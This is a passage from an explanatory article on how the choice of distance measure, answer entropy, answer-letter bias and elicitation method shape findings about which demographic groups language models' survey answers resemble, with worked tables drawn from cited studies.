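Under the other measures, the model becomes closer to Group A only when Group A has an even higher weight in the mixture, about 0.60 for KL from group to model, 0.61 for Jensen-Shannon distance and 0.62 for KL from model to group.

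At a weight of 0.5, the OpinionQA score would be 0.82 for Group A and 0.89 for Group B. That gap of 0.07 is more than twice the 0.026 gap between the richest and poorest income brackets for ada. A difference as large as those researchers report between groups can therefore favor Group B even though only Group A's answers are in the model.

The thresholds are all a little above one half for a geometric reason. If Group B were exactly uniform, the mixture would lie on a straight line between the two groups, and under total variation or Wasserstein distance it would be halfway at w = 0.5. If Group B were a diluted version of Group A, with weight b on Group A's answers, the threshold would be (1 + b)/2. For b = 0.5, the model would need more than 75 percent weight on Group A's answers to be closer to Group A. Two groups are therefore especially easy to confuse when they have similar leanings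 but one is less united.

At a weight of 0.5, the model is in fact closer to Group B, since 17.5 percent of its answers would have to change to match Group B, compared with 22.5 percent to match Group A. But it would be wrong to conclude that Group B's views shaped the model. Relative to a uniform answer, the model has moved 0.225 closer to Group A and 0.075 further from Group B. This is the reason for subtracting a uniform baseline.

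### What if the model gives only one answer?

A sharp model such as text-davinci-003 is at the other extreme, and newer models can be just as concentrated. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked a model 20 OpinionQA questions with five personas per question, repeating each combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time.

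Suppose a model puts all its weight on option j. It has a surplus there and a shortage wherever else people answered, so the formulas become very short:

total variation = 1 − group's share on j

KL(model to group) = −ln(group's share on j)

Wasserstein distance = average distance of the group's answers from j

When the model puts all its probability on answer j, KL from group to model is infinite unless everyone in the group chose j. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon distance and KL from model to group depend only on the group's share on j and fall as that share rises. On a single question, these three measures therefore always rank groups the same way, and entropy does not enter any of them.

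The table gives the results for Groups A and B from the mixture example, with bold for the closer group.

| Model's only answer | Total variation to A | Total variation to B | KL, model to A | KL, model to B | Wasserstein to A | Wasserstein to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | **0.30** | 0.70 | **0.36** | 1.20 | **0.43** | 1.30 |
| Option 2 | 0.80 | **0.70** | 1.61 | **1.20** | **0.83** | 0.90 |
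| Option 3 | 0.93 | **0.80** | 2.66 | **1.61** | 1.63 | **1.10** |
| Option 4 | 0.97 | **0.80** | 3.51 | **1.61** | 2.57 | **1.70** |

Group A's answers are more concentrated, and its total variation distance from the model ranges from 0.30 to 0.97 depending on which option the model picks. Group B's stays between 0.70 and 0.80. A group whose members mostly agree therefore appears closest to the model if the model picks the group's most common answer, and usually farthest if it doesn't. When the model picks option 2, Group A is still closer by Wasserstein distance, because most of its members are only one step away, but Group B is closer by measures that ignore the order of the options.

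Both total variation columns average 0.75, as they would for any group when there are four options, because the four shares add up to 1. Under total variation, a sharp model that picked its option at random on each question would therefore be no closer to one group than another in the long run, whereas a uniform model is always closer to groups with evenly spread answers. Under KL and Wasserstein distance, the same random choice would put the sharp model closer to Group B. Its average KL would be 1.41 for Group B and 2.03 for the other group, and its average Wasserstein distance would be 1.25 for Group B and 1.37 for the other group.

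Sharp models don't usually choose at random, but their choices may still have little to do with a group's views. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked language models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums and compared their votes with the recommendations of six parties. Grok 4.20 voted yes only three times. It rejected 91 percent of the proposals on which yes was the progressive choice and 94 percent of those on which yes was the conservative choice. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change. A model that always voted no would agree with each party as often as that party recommended a no, so the closest party would be the one that opposed the most proposals, whatever its reasons.

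The Wasserstein formula also makes OpinionQA scores easy to interpret for sharp models. For example, text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 for people with incomes under $30,000, which means that their answers were, on average, about 31 percent of the scale's length away from the model's. On a four-option question, that is about 0.9 of a step.

Hong and colleagues found that the Wasserstein distance between the answers of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and those of human respondents rose with the entropy of the human answers. They compared questions rather than groups, and concluded that the model performs worse when opinions are diverse. Some of that pattern could be mechanical, because a model that always chose the most popular answer would have a distance of zero on questions where everyone agreed, and its distance would tend to grow as people's answers spread out. The correlation alone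 can't show whether a model misestimates people's opinions or only reports the majority view.

### What if the answer is always in the middle?

A model that always picks the middle of a scale is also sharp, and its Wasserstein distance to a group is the average distance of the group's answers from the middle. This distance ranks groups from most moderate to most extreme, regardless of which side of the middle their answers fall on. On a five-point scale, a group in which everyone strongly agrees and one in which everyone strongly disagrees are both two steps away from the model.

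This can look the same as a uniform model in a summary of political position, because both have an average answer at the centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight models on economic and social questions, warns that a model can end up near the centre by repeatedly choosing moderate answers or by giving strong answers that cancel out. The study attributes a small model's position near the centre to a weak response to the content of the questions rather than to centrist views.

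This distinction affects which group appears closest to the model. In the next table, which uses a five-point scale, a centrist group has shares of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 percent, an even group has 20 percent on every option, and a polarized group has 40, 8, 4, 8 and 40 percent.

| Group | Model always picks the middle | Uniform model, whole distributions compared | Uniform model, random answer compared with each person |
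|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist | **0.60** | 0.60 | **1.36** |
| Even | 1.20 | **0** | 1.60 |
| Polarized | 1.76 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

The first two columns of figures are Wasserstein distances. For the last column, the researchers would draw one random answer from the uniform model, measure its distance from each person's answer, and average the results over many draws. The centrist group then comes out closest even though the model is uniform, because a random answer can never be very far from people in the middle but is often far from people at the ends.

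Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) note this advantage for people who give less extreme answers in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, a regular survey of values and attitudes. They asked each model every question 20 times, kept its most common answer, and averaged the distance between that answer and each respondent's. Their score is therefore a rescaled version of the sharp-model Wasserstein distance.

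To see what moderation alone would produce, Wightman and colleagues also scored an artificial model that always answered at the exact midpoint. Its answers matched some social groups better than others, which shows that groups differ in how extreme their answers are. But its pattern was too different from that of the real models to explain the main results, including the higher scores for more educated and better-off respondents. They acknowledge that moderation may still explain part of the results, especially for models that often answer near the middle. Their main text names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as such models, while their appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large.

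These three models also have the highest overall scores of the ten, at 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.708 for Mistral Large and 0.703 for Claude Opus 4.6. Middle answers may have contributed to this, because on a scale from 0 to 10, an answer of 5 is never more than 5 points from anyone's, while an answer of 0 or 10 can be 10 points away.

Squaring the differences increases the advantage of moderate groups. Barmettler used a squared score to compare models with Swiss politicians on a questionnaire that codes "no" as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100. A definite yes or no is twice as far from 50 as a hesitant one, but the squared difference is four times as large. The models could not choose 50, but Barmettler assigned that value to missing or unreadable answers. When Barmettler used absolute differences instead, however, each model's ranking of the parties stayed nearly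 the same, with a correlation of 0.984.

What a ranking of groups measures therefore depends on the model's entropy. When the model is near uniform, the ranking mostly reflects how evenly each group spreads its answers, whereas with a sharp model it reflects how many people chose the model's option or one close to it. A model's entropy can also vary between surveys. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measured how often two independent answers from a model agree, compared with answers from two people in the same group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models concentrated too heavily on single answers in all three surveys, but how heavily depended on the model and the survey. When the closest group differs between two models, as it did between ada and text-davinci-003, the cause could therefore be a difference in entropy rather than in whose views the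 models absorbed.

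## Does this happen with real models and real surveys?

Only tests on real models can show whether they answer evenly enough for this to matter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and presented the results in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The models include GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, and none of the 43 is still current.

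Their main survey was the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 form, about topics such as sex, schooling, health insurance, marital status and income, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million respondents. For questions that people answer with a number, such as age, they gave the models ranges to choose from.

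The questions ask for facts about "this person", but the prompt doesn't describe anyone, so a model can only reflect how common each answer is in some population. Americans are split almost equally by sex, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether the person gave birth in the past 12 months. A model that had learned the makeup of any ordinary population should therefore have high entropy on the question about sex and low entropy on the one about giving birth.

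For a given base model, normalized entropy was much the same whatever the question. It depended instead on the model's size, rising by a roughly constant amount each time the size was multiplied by a given factor, and the largest base models' answers were often close to uniform. The researchers tried eight other ways of asking, including an interview format and an instruction to answer as a member of a US household. The findings held for the models with public weights, the only ones they could afford to rerun.

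### Which letter does the model prefer?

A model's answers can be uneven because it favors an option or because it favors the letter in front of it. To separate the two, the researchers kept the letters in alphabetical order, rearranged the options behind them, and measured what they called A-bias:

A-bias = average probability of "A" over the option orders − 1/k

Again, k is the number of options. A model with no preference for any letter scores 0, because each option is labeled "A" equally often. A model that always answers "A" scores 0.5 on a two-option question and 0.75 on a four-option one.

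All the models had substantial A-bias, meaning they favored the answer labeled "A". The bias was strongest in models with at most a few billion parameters, which tended to give the same letter almost regardless of the question. As a result, GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many men or far too many women, depending on whether the sex question listed "male" or "female" first. Post-trained models were about as biased as base models.

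Since "A" always came first in that experiment, the preference could have been for the first position rather than the letter. In a second experiment, on open models only, the researchers shuffled letters and positions independently, so a question might list "B. Female" above "A. Male". They collected 3,000 answer distributions for each model and question. Letter and position each had a statistically significant effect on most questions, but the effect of the letter was significant on more of them and weakened less as model size increased.

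They suspected that the small models preferred "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins even more sentences, the small models switched to preferring "I". Using labels with more similar frequencies, such as "R", "S" and "N", reduced the letter bias somewhat. But position bias then became considerably stronger, so without a strongly favored letter, the models' answers depended more on the order of the options.

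The letter a model chooses most often isn't always "A". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of cultural values, reviews the dispute over option order and cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on 1,000 questions, with each letter correct equally often. LLaMA-30B chose "A" 34.6 percent of the time and "D" 15.8 percent, while GPT-3.5-Turbo chose "C" most often, at 32.3 percent. Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't eliminate this bias.

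Those questions had correct answers, which can limit a model's preference for a particular letter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models, cites a test by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. Above that range, the models were right too often for the order of the options to matter. When a model is asked a census question about a person nobody has described, there is no correct answer to limit its letter preference.

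### What remains after averaging over the orders?

Survey researchers deal with order effects in people by showing the answer options to different respondents in different orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did the equivalent for models by averaging each option's probability over every possible order. They call the result the adjusted response.

Their illustration uses the birth question. With "yes" as option A, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.82 and "B" 0.11. With "no" as option A, it gives "A" 0.80 and "B" 0.15. Rescaling each pair to add up to 1 and averaging each answer's probability across the two orderings gives the following.

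| Order of the options | Yes | No | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| A. No, B. Yes | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Adjusted response | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The model seems to have a fairly clear answer in either order alone, but the two answers contradict each other and almost entirely cancel out when combined.

Four answer options can be arranged in 24 orders, and seven in 5,040. The researchers therefore used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI charged for every query.

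After adjustment, base models of every size had a normalized entropy of about 1 on every question. Larger models had shown higher entropy in the first experiment only because they preferred "A" less strongly.

Post-trained models varied more from question to question, though their answers were still generally more evenly spread than census respondents'. The extra variation didn't reliably bring them closer to the census. Post-training seemed to reduce the divergence only above about 70 billion parameters, and even above that size every model remained closer on average to a uniform answer than to the US population or any state. GPT-4 did best, with answers closer to the census than to uniform on 6 of the 25 questions.

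This is a hard test for a model to pass. As with the earlier mixtures of a group's answers and a uniform answer, a model's answers can be almost halfway from uniform to the census by total variation distance and still count as closer to uniform. GPT-4's failure on 19 questions therefore doesn't mean it had no information about how Americans would answer them.

KL divergence from model to population, the measure the researchers used, sets the bar higher still on lopsided questions. A model is closer to the census than to uniform by this measure when

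sum over options of model share × ln(k × census share) > 0

If 2 percent of people answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the model has to put less than 17 percent on "yes" to count as closer to the census. With total variation, the threshold would be 26 percent. Some of GPT-4's 19 failures could in principle be successes under another measure, but the later tests on opinion surveys show that the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole result.

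The researchers also had the models fill in entire questionnaires. After each question, they drew an answer at random according to the model's probabilities and added it to the prompt, so that when the model reached the question on age, for instance, the prompt already included the person's sex. They generated 100,000 artificial respondents per model, or 500 for GPT-4. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, to tell artificial respondents from real ones. It was right more than 90 percent of the time for every model, whether or not the answer options were shuffled.

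They inferred that the total variation distance between the artificial and the real records was above 0.9. This claim is slightly too strong. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × total variation, so 90 percent accuracy guarantees a distance of at least 0.8, which is still very large. But the classifier looks at combinations of answers, so it would also detect a model that matched the real distribution of answers to each question but combined those answers implausibly.

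### Which groups came out closest?

If the models' answers are near uniform, ranking groups by similarity to each model should give about the same order every time, starting with the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. To test this, the researchers used the 50 states as groups and plotted each model's average divergence from each state against the average entropy of that state's answers.

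The states' average normalized entropies differ little, ranging from roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Even so, for model after model, the divergence fell almost linearly as entropy rose. Differences between states were generally larger than differences between models, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded that the measure reflects the populations more than the models. A model's training data and the people who rated its answers seemed to have little influence on which state it matched best.

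A result about census facts may not hold for opinions, so they repeated the analysis on the surveys that earlier studies had used. One was the Pew panel behind OpinionQA, with about 1,500 questions and 60 demographic groups. The other combined Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey, with about 2,300 questions and 60 countries. They also used the original studies' measures, Wasserstein distance for the Pew panel and Jensen-Shannon distance for the countries. Similarity scores again rose with the entropy of a group's answers, and every tested model's answers were closer to the uniform distribution than to the answers of any group or country. Because this happened under three different measures, the direction of the KL divergence can't be the only cause.

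Letter preferences may particularly distort results in the global data, because its rating scales don't all run in the same direction. A model that always favors "A" would pick the positive end of some scales and the negative end of others, without either answer reflecting an opinion. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used 180 of these rating-scale questions and first had to make their direction consistent.

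The extension to Pew's questions changes how the OpinionQA findings can be interpreted. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models most resembled lower-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic respondents. In the same data, these groups' answers are the closest to uniform when compared with those of other income, ideological and religious groups. Over-65s and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, gave the answers furthest from uniform among age and marital-status groups.

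A near-uniform model would score low with people over 65, and its scores would fall steadily as income rises. The base model ada shows both patterns, so explaining them doesn't require a theory about who writes on the internet. The crowdworker explanation could not account for ada's low score with people over 65.

On the Pew panel, only three models had scores that did not follow group entropy when the answer options were in their usual order. They were Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All three are post-trained, and their initial training used the most computing power. After the researchers averaged over option orders, these models behaved much like their base versions and all the others.

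The researchers attribute such differences to labeling and ordering biases, which averaging removes. This is plausible, since a real affinity with a group should persist when the options are reordered. But averaging can also weaken a real affinity until the group's entropy outweighs it, and this is the more important possibility for the most capable models in the study.

### Does the averaging itself create the evenness?

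A model that always answers "A" has zero entropy for any single ordering of the options. The adjusted response averages the model's answers over all orderings, and because each option is labeled "A" equally often, the result is uniform and has the maximum possible entropy.

The same thing happens in part to models with a weaker habit. Suppose a fraction λ of a model's probability always goes to its favorite letter and the rest follows what the options mean. Then

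adjusted response = λ × uniform + (1 − λ) × response to the content

This has the same form as the earlier mixture of Group A and a uniform answer. If λ is 0.8 and the response to the content matches Group A's shares of 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent, the adjusted response is about 34, 24, 21 and 21 percent, with a normalized entropy of 0.98. On a chart of entropies, this model would be hard to distinguish from one with no information, although a fifth of its probability is distributed exactly like Group A's answers.

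An adjusted response near uniform therefore suggests that the content of the options had little effect on the model's answer, not that the model has a balanced opinion. Someone who had thought about a question and found the options evenly balanced would give the same answer in either order, but the model in the birth example reversed its answer when the options switched places.

Plain averaging also assumes that the letter habit and the response to content add up. The habit could instead multiply the odds of whichever option is labeled "A" by a fixed factor. In the birth example, the odds of "yes" are about 7.5 to 1 in the first order and 0.19 to 1 in the second. Taking the square root of their product cancels the factor and gives odds of 1.18 to 1, or 54 percent "yes". Averaging gives 52 percent, and both results are far from the census figure.

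The difference is larger when a model does respond to the content. A model might answer "yes" 80 percent of the time based on content alone but have the same letter habit, which multiplies the odds by about 6.3. It would then say "yes" with probability 0.96 in one order and 0.39 in the other. Averaging these gives 68 percent, which makes the model look more uniform than it is. *Bits or permutations?* describes an alternative called PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each letter from a small number of reordered questions and then uses that estimate to correct the remaining answers.

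*Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-written messages distort people's views, expresses more doubt that any correction can work. It describes position bias as hard to remove because of an identifiability problem, in which the data may not determine which part of an answer comes from the order of the options. If the options are shown in only one order, a result of 88 percent "yes" could come entirely from the option's letter or entirely from its content. Testing every order makes it possible to measure the average effect of the letters, but the estimated response to content alone still depends on how one assumes the two effects combine.

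The study proposes keeping the order that surveys normally use, from positive to negative, and treating any effect of that order as part of ordinary communication. Reversing the scale as a check moved one of the study's summary scores only from 0.570 to 0.584. Keeping the usual order has some merit for ordinal questions, where a fully shuffled scale ("a fair amount", "not at all", "a great deal", "not too much") would seem odd to anyone.

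The averaged result depends on which option orders are included. If a four-option scale is shown only in its normal and reversed orders, a model that always answers "A" ends up with half its weight on each end, so it looks polarized, with a normalized entropy of 0.5. Rotating the options through four orders, so that each option appears once behind every letter, makes the same model's averaged answers exactly uniform.

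To the charge that averaging produces their result, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can reply that a state's entropy was linked to its closeness to the models even before adjustment. Adjustment changed how the models ranked, but the trend across states remained.

For the measure they used on the census, there is a mathematical reason for this. KL divergence from model to group splits into two parts:

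KL(model to group) = −entropy of model − sum of model share × ln(group share)

The first part is the same for every group. The second is a weighted average of the group's logarithms, with the model's shares as weights, so the gaps between groups are exactly the same whether one averages the model's answers over the orders first or calculates a divergence for each order and averages those. Adjustment only adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each model, so it can change the ranking of the models but not the ranking of the states.

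The exact result holds for an average over all orders of the answer choices, but the unadjusted responses come from only one order. With 25 questions, a single order will often behave like a random draw, but it can also favor high-entropy groups directly. The birth question lists "yes" first, so a model that always answers "A" is closest to the state with the largest share of "yes" answers. Because "yes" is rare in every state, that state also has the highest entropy on the question.

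So the reply rebuts the claim that averaging produces the trend, but it doesn't show that the models were near uniform before adjustment. Small models with a strong preference for "A" had very concentrated answer distributions before adjustment and still followed the trend. This is arguably a bigger problem for ranking groups, since a model can produce the pattern either by spreading its answers evenly or by sticking to one letter regardless of the question.

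A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options may still know something about the population. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on the same census survey, but described a person before asking about them. Given details such as age and sex, a model had to estimate, for example, how likely the person was to earn more than $50,000. The probabilities separated the two groups well, with people who did earn more than $50,000 tending to receive higher ones.

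However, the probabilities were poorly calibrated, with base models too unsure and post-trained models too sure. A model can rank people perfectly even if its answers are almost uniform, for example by giving every high earner 51 percent and everyone else 49 percent. Cruz and colleagues found that post-trained models gave much better calibrated estimates when asked to state a probability as a number, though these estimates were slightly worse at telling people apart. So the adjusted responses lack information in the answer-letter probabilities when the prompt describes no person, but the model may hold more information than that format brings out.

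### What does the correlation prove?

With KL divergence from model to group, the difference between two groups' scores has two parts. The first is the difference that a uniform model, which gives every answer equal probability, would produce. The second comes from the model's departures from uniform. When scores closely track group entropy, the first part is larger, so a group's top ranking is not by itself evidence that its views shaped the model.

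The second part can be nonzero, because a model can take all its information from one group and still score as closer to another. To detect the first group's influence, researchers would have to remove the uniform part and examine the remainder, or compare groups with equal entropy.

Entropy is also correlated with other differences between the groups. In the Pew data, poorer respondents spread their answers more evenly. If a model were also trained on more text by poorer people, entropy and training data would predict the same ranking by income. The 60 groups aren't 60 independent tests either, because the same respondents are counted under income, age, and religion.

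The agreement among so many models on the ranking is evidence against explanations that depend on one company's crowdworkers. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on training data, because models trained on similar snapshots of the internet would also share a ranking. The entropy explanation is simpler, and it also explains why the models' answers are closer to uniform than to any group's answers, which a surplus of text by one group would not explain.

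Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say their observation explains some of the earlier findings. It accounts well for the results of the base models in OpinionQA but poorly for those of text-davinci-003, because that model's closest groups were liberal, educated and wealthy, and the richest respondents are not the ones with the most even answers.

The team suggested that this shift toward wealthier groups could be an artifact of systematic biases, but they did not test this on the models concerned. Running OpenAI's models on the opinion surveys would have exceeded their budget, so their Pew results come from open models such as Llama, none of which were among the nine models in OpinionQA.

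The overall trends in the original study also held when the answer options were shuffled, which is evidence against a simple ordering artifact. With a random order for each question, a preference for "A" would fall on a different kind of answer each time and tend to average out over 1,498 questions. Although text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option, it most likely did respond to the content of many questions, and its ranking probably reflects which groups most often gave answers similar to its own.

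Later research gives firmer support to the claim that answer letters and positions affect models' choices than to the claim that multiple-choice questions push models toward uniform answers. Didenko and colleagues treat the size of the ordering bias as well established and only its direction as disputed. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same answer position up to 91.67 percent of the time, and another on the World Values Survey in which ten models showed substantial selection bias under every scoring method. They report that researchers still disagree about the second claim. Kabir and colleagues, for instance, found that cultural differences became stronger when models could answer freely.

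A similar problem appears in work on national cultures. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' outputs for different countries were close together on six cultural dimensions, and near the middle of almost every one. Its researchers decided that measuring raw distance from a country's true position was not enough, so they also measured how far a model's output was from the global average. Including this second measure left the top three models in place but changed the order of the next six.

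The closest later test of the link with entropy found the opposite relationship. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 498 of the most contentious OpinionQA questions and told it to answer as a member of a particular group. For every group, the model's answers differed significantly from the group's real answers on at least three quarters of the questions. The share of groups that differed significantly from the model rose from about 35 percent on the least divisive questions to nearly all on the most divisive.

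A near-uniform model would have shown the reverse, with its best matches on the most divisive questions, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers weren't close to uniform under the conditions that Hong and colleagues used. This doesn't refute the census study, which compared groups across a whole survey, averaged over option orders and assigned the model no persona. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a 2026 test in which answers sampled from a post-trained model were even more concentrated, with an average entropy of 9 percent of the maximum.

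## Do current models still give near-uniform answers?

Post-trained models, the kind most people use, mostly don't give near-uniform answers. Their token probabilities and sampled answers are usually more concentrated on a few options than people's answers are. When asked to state percentages, the same models often come much closer to people's real answers. Base models are harder to classify, because many are about as far from people's answers as a uniform answer would be, without being uniform themselves.

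### How does the elicitation method change the answer?

An elicitation method is a way of obtaining an answer distribution from a model. Santurkar and colleagues used token probabilities, which take a single query but are available only if the company running the model discloses them. With repeated sampling, researchers ask the question many times and count the answers, often giving the model a different persona (a short description of a person to imitate) each time. With stated percentages, they ask the model once to write out what percentage of a group would choose each option.

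If a model replies with a single letter, token probabilities and repeated sampling should roughly agree, because each reply is a draw from those probabilities. The percentages a model states can differ completely, because they are a forecast of other people's answers. A model could estimate that 60 percent of Catholics support a policy and still answer "oppose" every time it is asked the question directly.

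Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show that results depend on how a model gives its answer. They told models the coin's exact probability of heads and asked for a flip. The token probabilities were far from the number in the prompt. The results were much closer when the models wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

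They then tested five models on survey questions, asking each to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about how likely people were to read each of 235 books. In half the tests, the prompt also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the group's.

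| Model | Token probabilities | Written list of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | not tested | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic Haiku | not tested | 0.309 | 0.254 |

A uniform answer scored 0.363. When measured by token probabilities, all three models that had them did worse than the uniform answer. With the other two methods, all five models did better than it. GPT-4 had the largest error by token probabilities and almost the smallest by stated percentages, so the ranking of the models also depends on the method.

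Much of GPT-4's error came from putting too much probability on its top options. Raising a setting called temperature flattens token probabilities without changing the order of the options. With a suitable temperature, GPT-4's error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama's fell only to 0.469. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports a smaller improvement for a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. Using a single temperature for all OpinionQA questions reduced the model's average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Training it on human answers reduced the distance to 0.13 on questions it had not seen.

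Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Writing a list instead of stating percentages increased the error by 9 percent for GPT-3.5 and by 44 percent for Opus. Some of this increase could be chance, since 30 random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. But models may not draw such lists at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o wrote lists of 20 answers in nearly the same order every time, as if it were filling in the right proportions.

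That paper found a larger gap when every answer came from a separate query. On 100 OpinionQA questions, GPT-4o's error was 0.46 with one sampled answer from each of 100 personas and 0.22 with stated percentages. Raising the temperature within the permitted range can't fix this. In one test, the favored option led by 14 nats, but a 70–30 split requires a lead of only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Reducing the lead that much would take a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

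The sharpness increases with post-training. For the open model OLMo-2, the researchers measured how far repeated answers were from distributions they specified in the prompt. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three post-training stages. Not all additional training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained extensively on additional code scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.540.

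The researchers also varied the option order, wording and layout of the prompt between queries, which reduced GPT-4o's sampling error from 0.46 to 0.36. Similar averaging over option orders made the census answers near uniform, but here the answers did not just become uniform. The pooled answers from the open model Qwen3-8B were closer to its stated percentages (a distance of 0.291) than to uniform (0.360). Averaging can therefore reveal information that a single sharp answer hides, at least when the prompts include personas.

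*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated percentages tended to be more accurate for general-purpose models, while sampling tended to work better for models trained specifically on human behavior. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that token probabilities and stated percentages can also differ on which option is most common. Differences in sharpness can't explain this difference, because flattening a distribution never changes which option is most common.

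### Do base and post-trained models fail in different ways?

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions, using both sampling and stated percentages. The 59 four-option questions came from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. Each model answered under seven conditions: with no group specified, and as a Democrat, a Republican, a very liberal person, a very conservative person, a Protestant and someone with a high income.

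The sampling test used no answer letters, so a preference for "A" could not affect the results. The models answered each question 100 times in their own words, without seeing the options, and another language model matched each reply to one of Pew's options. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat", while post-trained models were instructed to answer as such a person. The matching added some error, as it agreed with a human annotator in only 74 percent of 200 checked cases. Between 13 and 21 percent of the base models' replies were unusable.

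The table shows average distances from the human answers over the seven conditions.

| Model | Sampled, total variation | Sampled, Wasserstein | Stated, total variation | Stated, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
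| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform answer | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The post-trained models' sampled answers were further from people's answers than uniform answers were in all 21 comparisons (three models under seven conditions), as measured by total variation. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the models' answers. The post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, measured by shared pairs of neighboring words, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

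The Wasserstein distances show that the base models did not answer almost uniformly, even though their total variation distances, from 0.248 to 0.274, are close to the uniform answer's 0.271. The base models misplaced about as many answers as a uniform guess would, but by a shorter average distance (Wasserstein distance divided by total variation), 1.6 to 1.7 steps compared with about 2.1. This is why they beat the uniform answer in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 by total variation.

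Which 11 comparisons they won depended heavily on the group. All three base models beat the uniform answer for Democrats and for very liberal people, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people. The models' errors varied less between groups than the uniform answer's. For Olmo 3 7B, they ranged from 0.222 to 0.276, while the uniform answer's error was 0.343 for very liberal people and 0.235 for very conservative people. On these questions, a model that answered uniformly would have seemed closest to very conservative people, regardless of its training data.

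Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the distance between every pair of groups in the human answers and in the sampled ones. The distances between groups were about 70 percent as large as the human ones for base models, and roughly twice as large for post-trained models. A post-trained model answering as a Democrat therefore tends to exaggerate how Democrats differ from other groups, while a base model understates the differences.

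The post-trained models did much better with stated percentages, which cut the 32B model's error from 0.427 to 0.185. The post-trained 7B model, with an error of 0.285, still did slightly worse than uniform. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest error, but the researchers tested it only with stated percentages, so the study can't show whether its sampled answers are as sharp as those of the smaller models. They also couldn't compare it with its base version, because companies don't release the base versions of their best models.

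One result resembles the older finding of near-uniform answers. In a separate test using token probabilities, the researchers compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base models did better than the post-trained ones at every size, but the largest base model's error rose to about that of a uniform answer. They suspect the cause is a stronger preference for certain positions. However, the sampled answers show that a model can have an error this large without answering uniformly.

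### How many models do better than a uniform guess?

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that combines 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. It uses token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones. A score of 100 means a perfect match with human answers, and 0 means the same error as a uniform guess.

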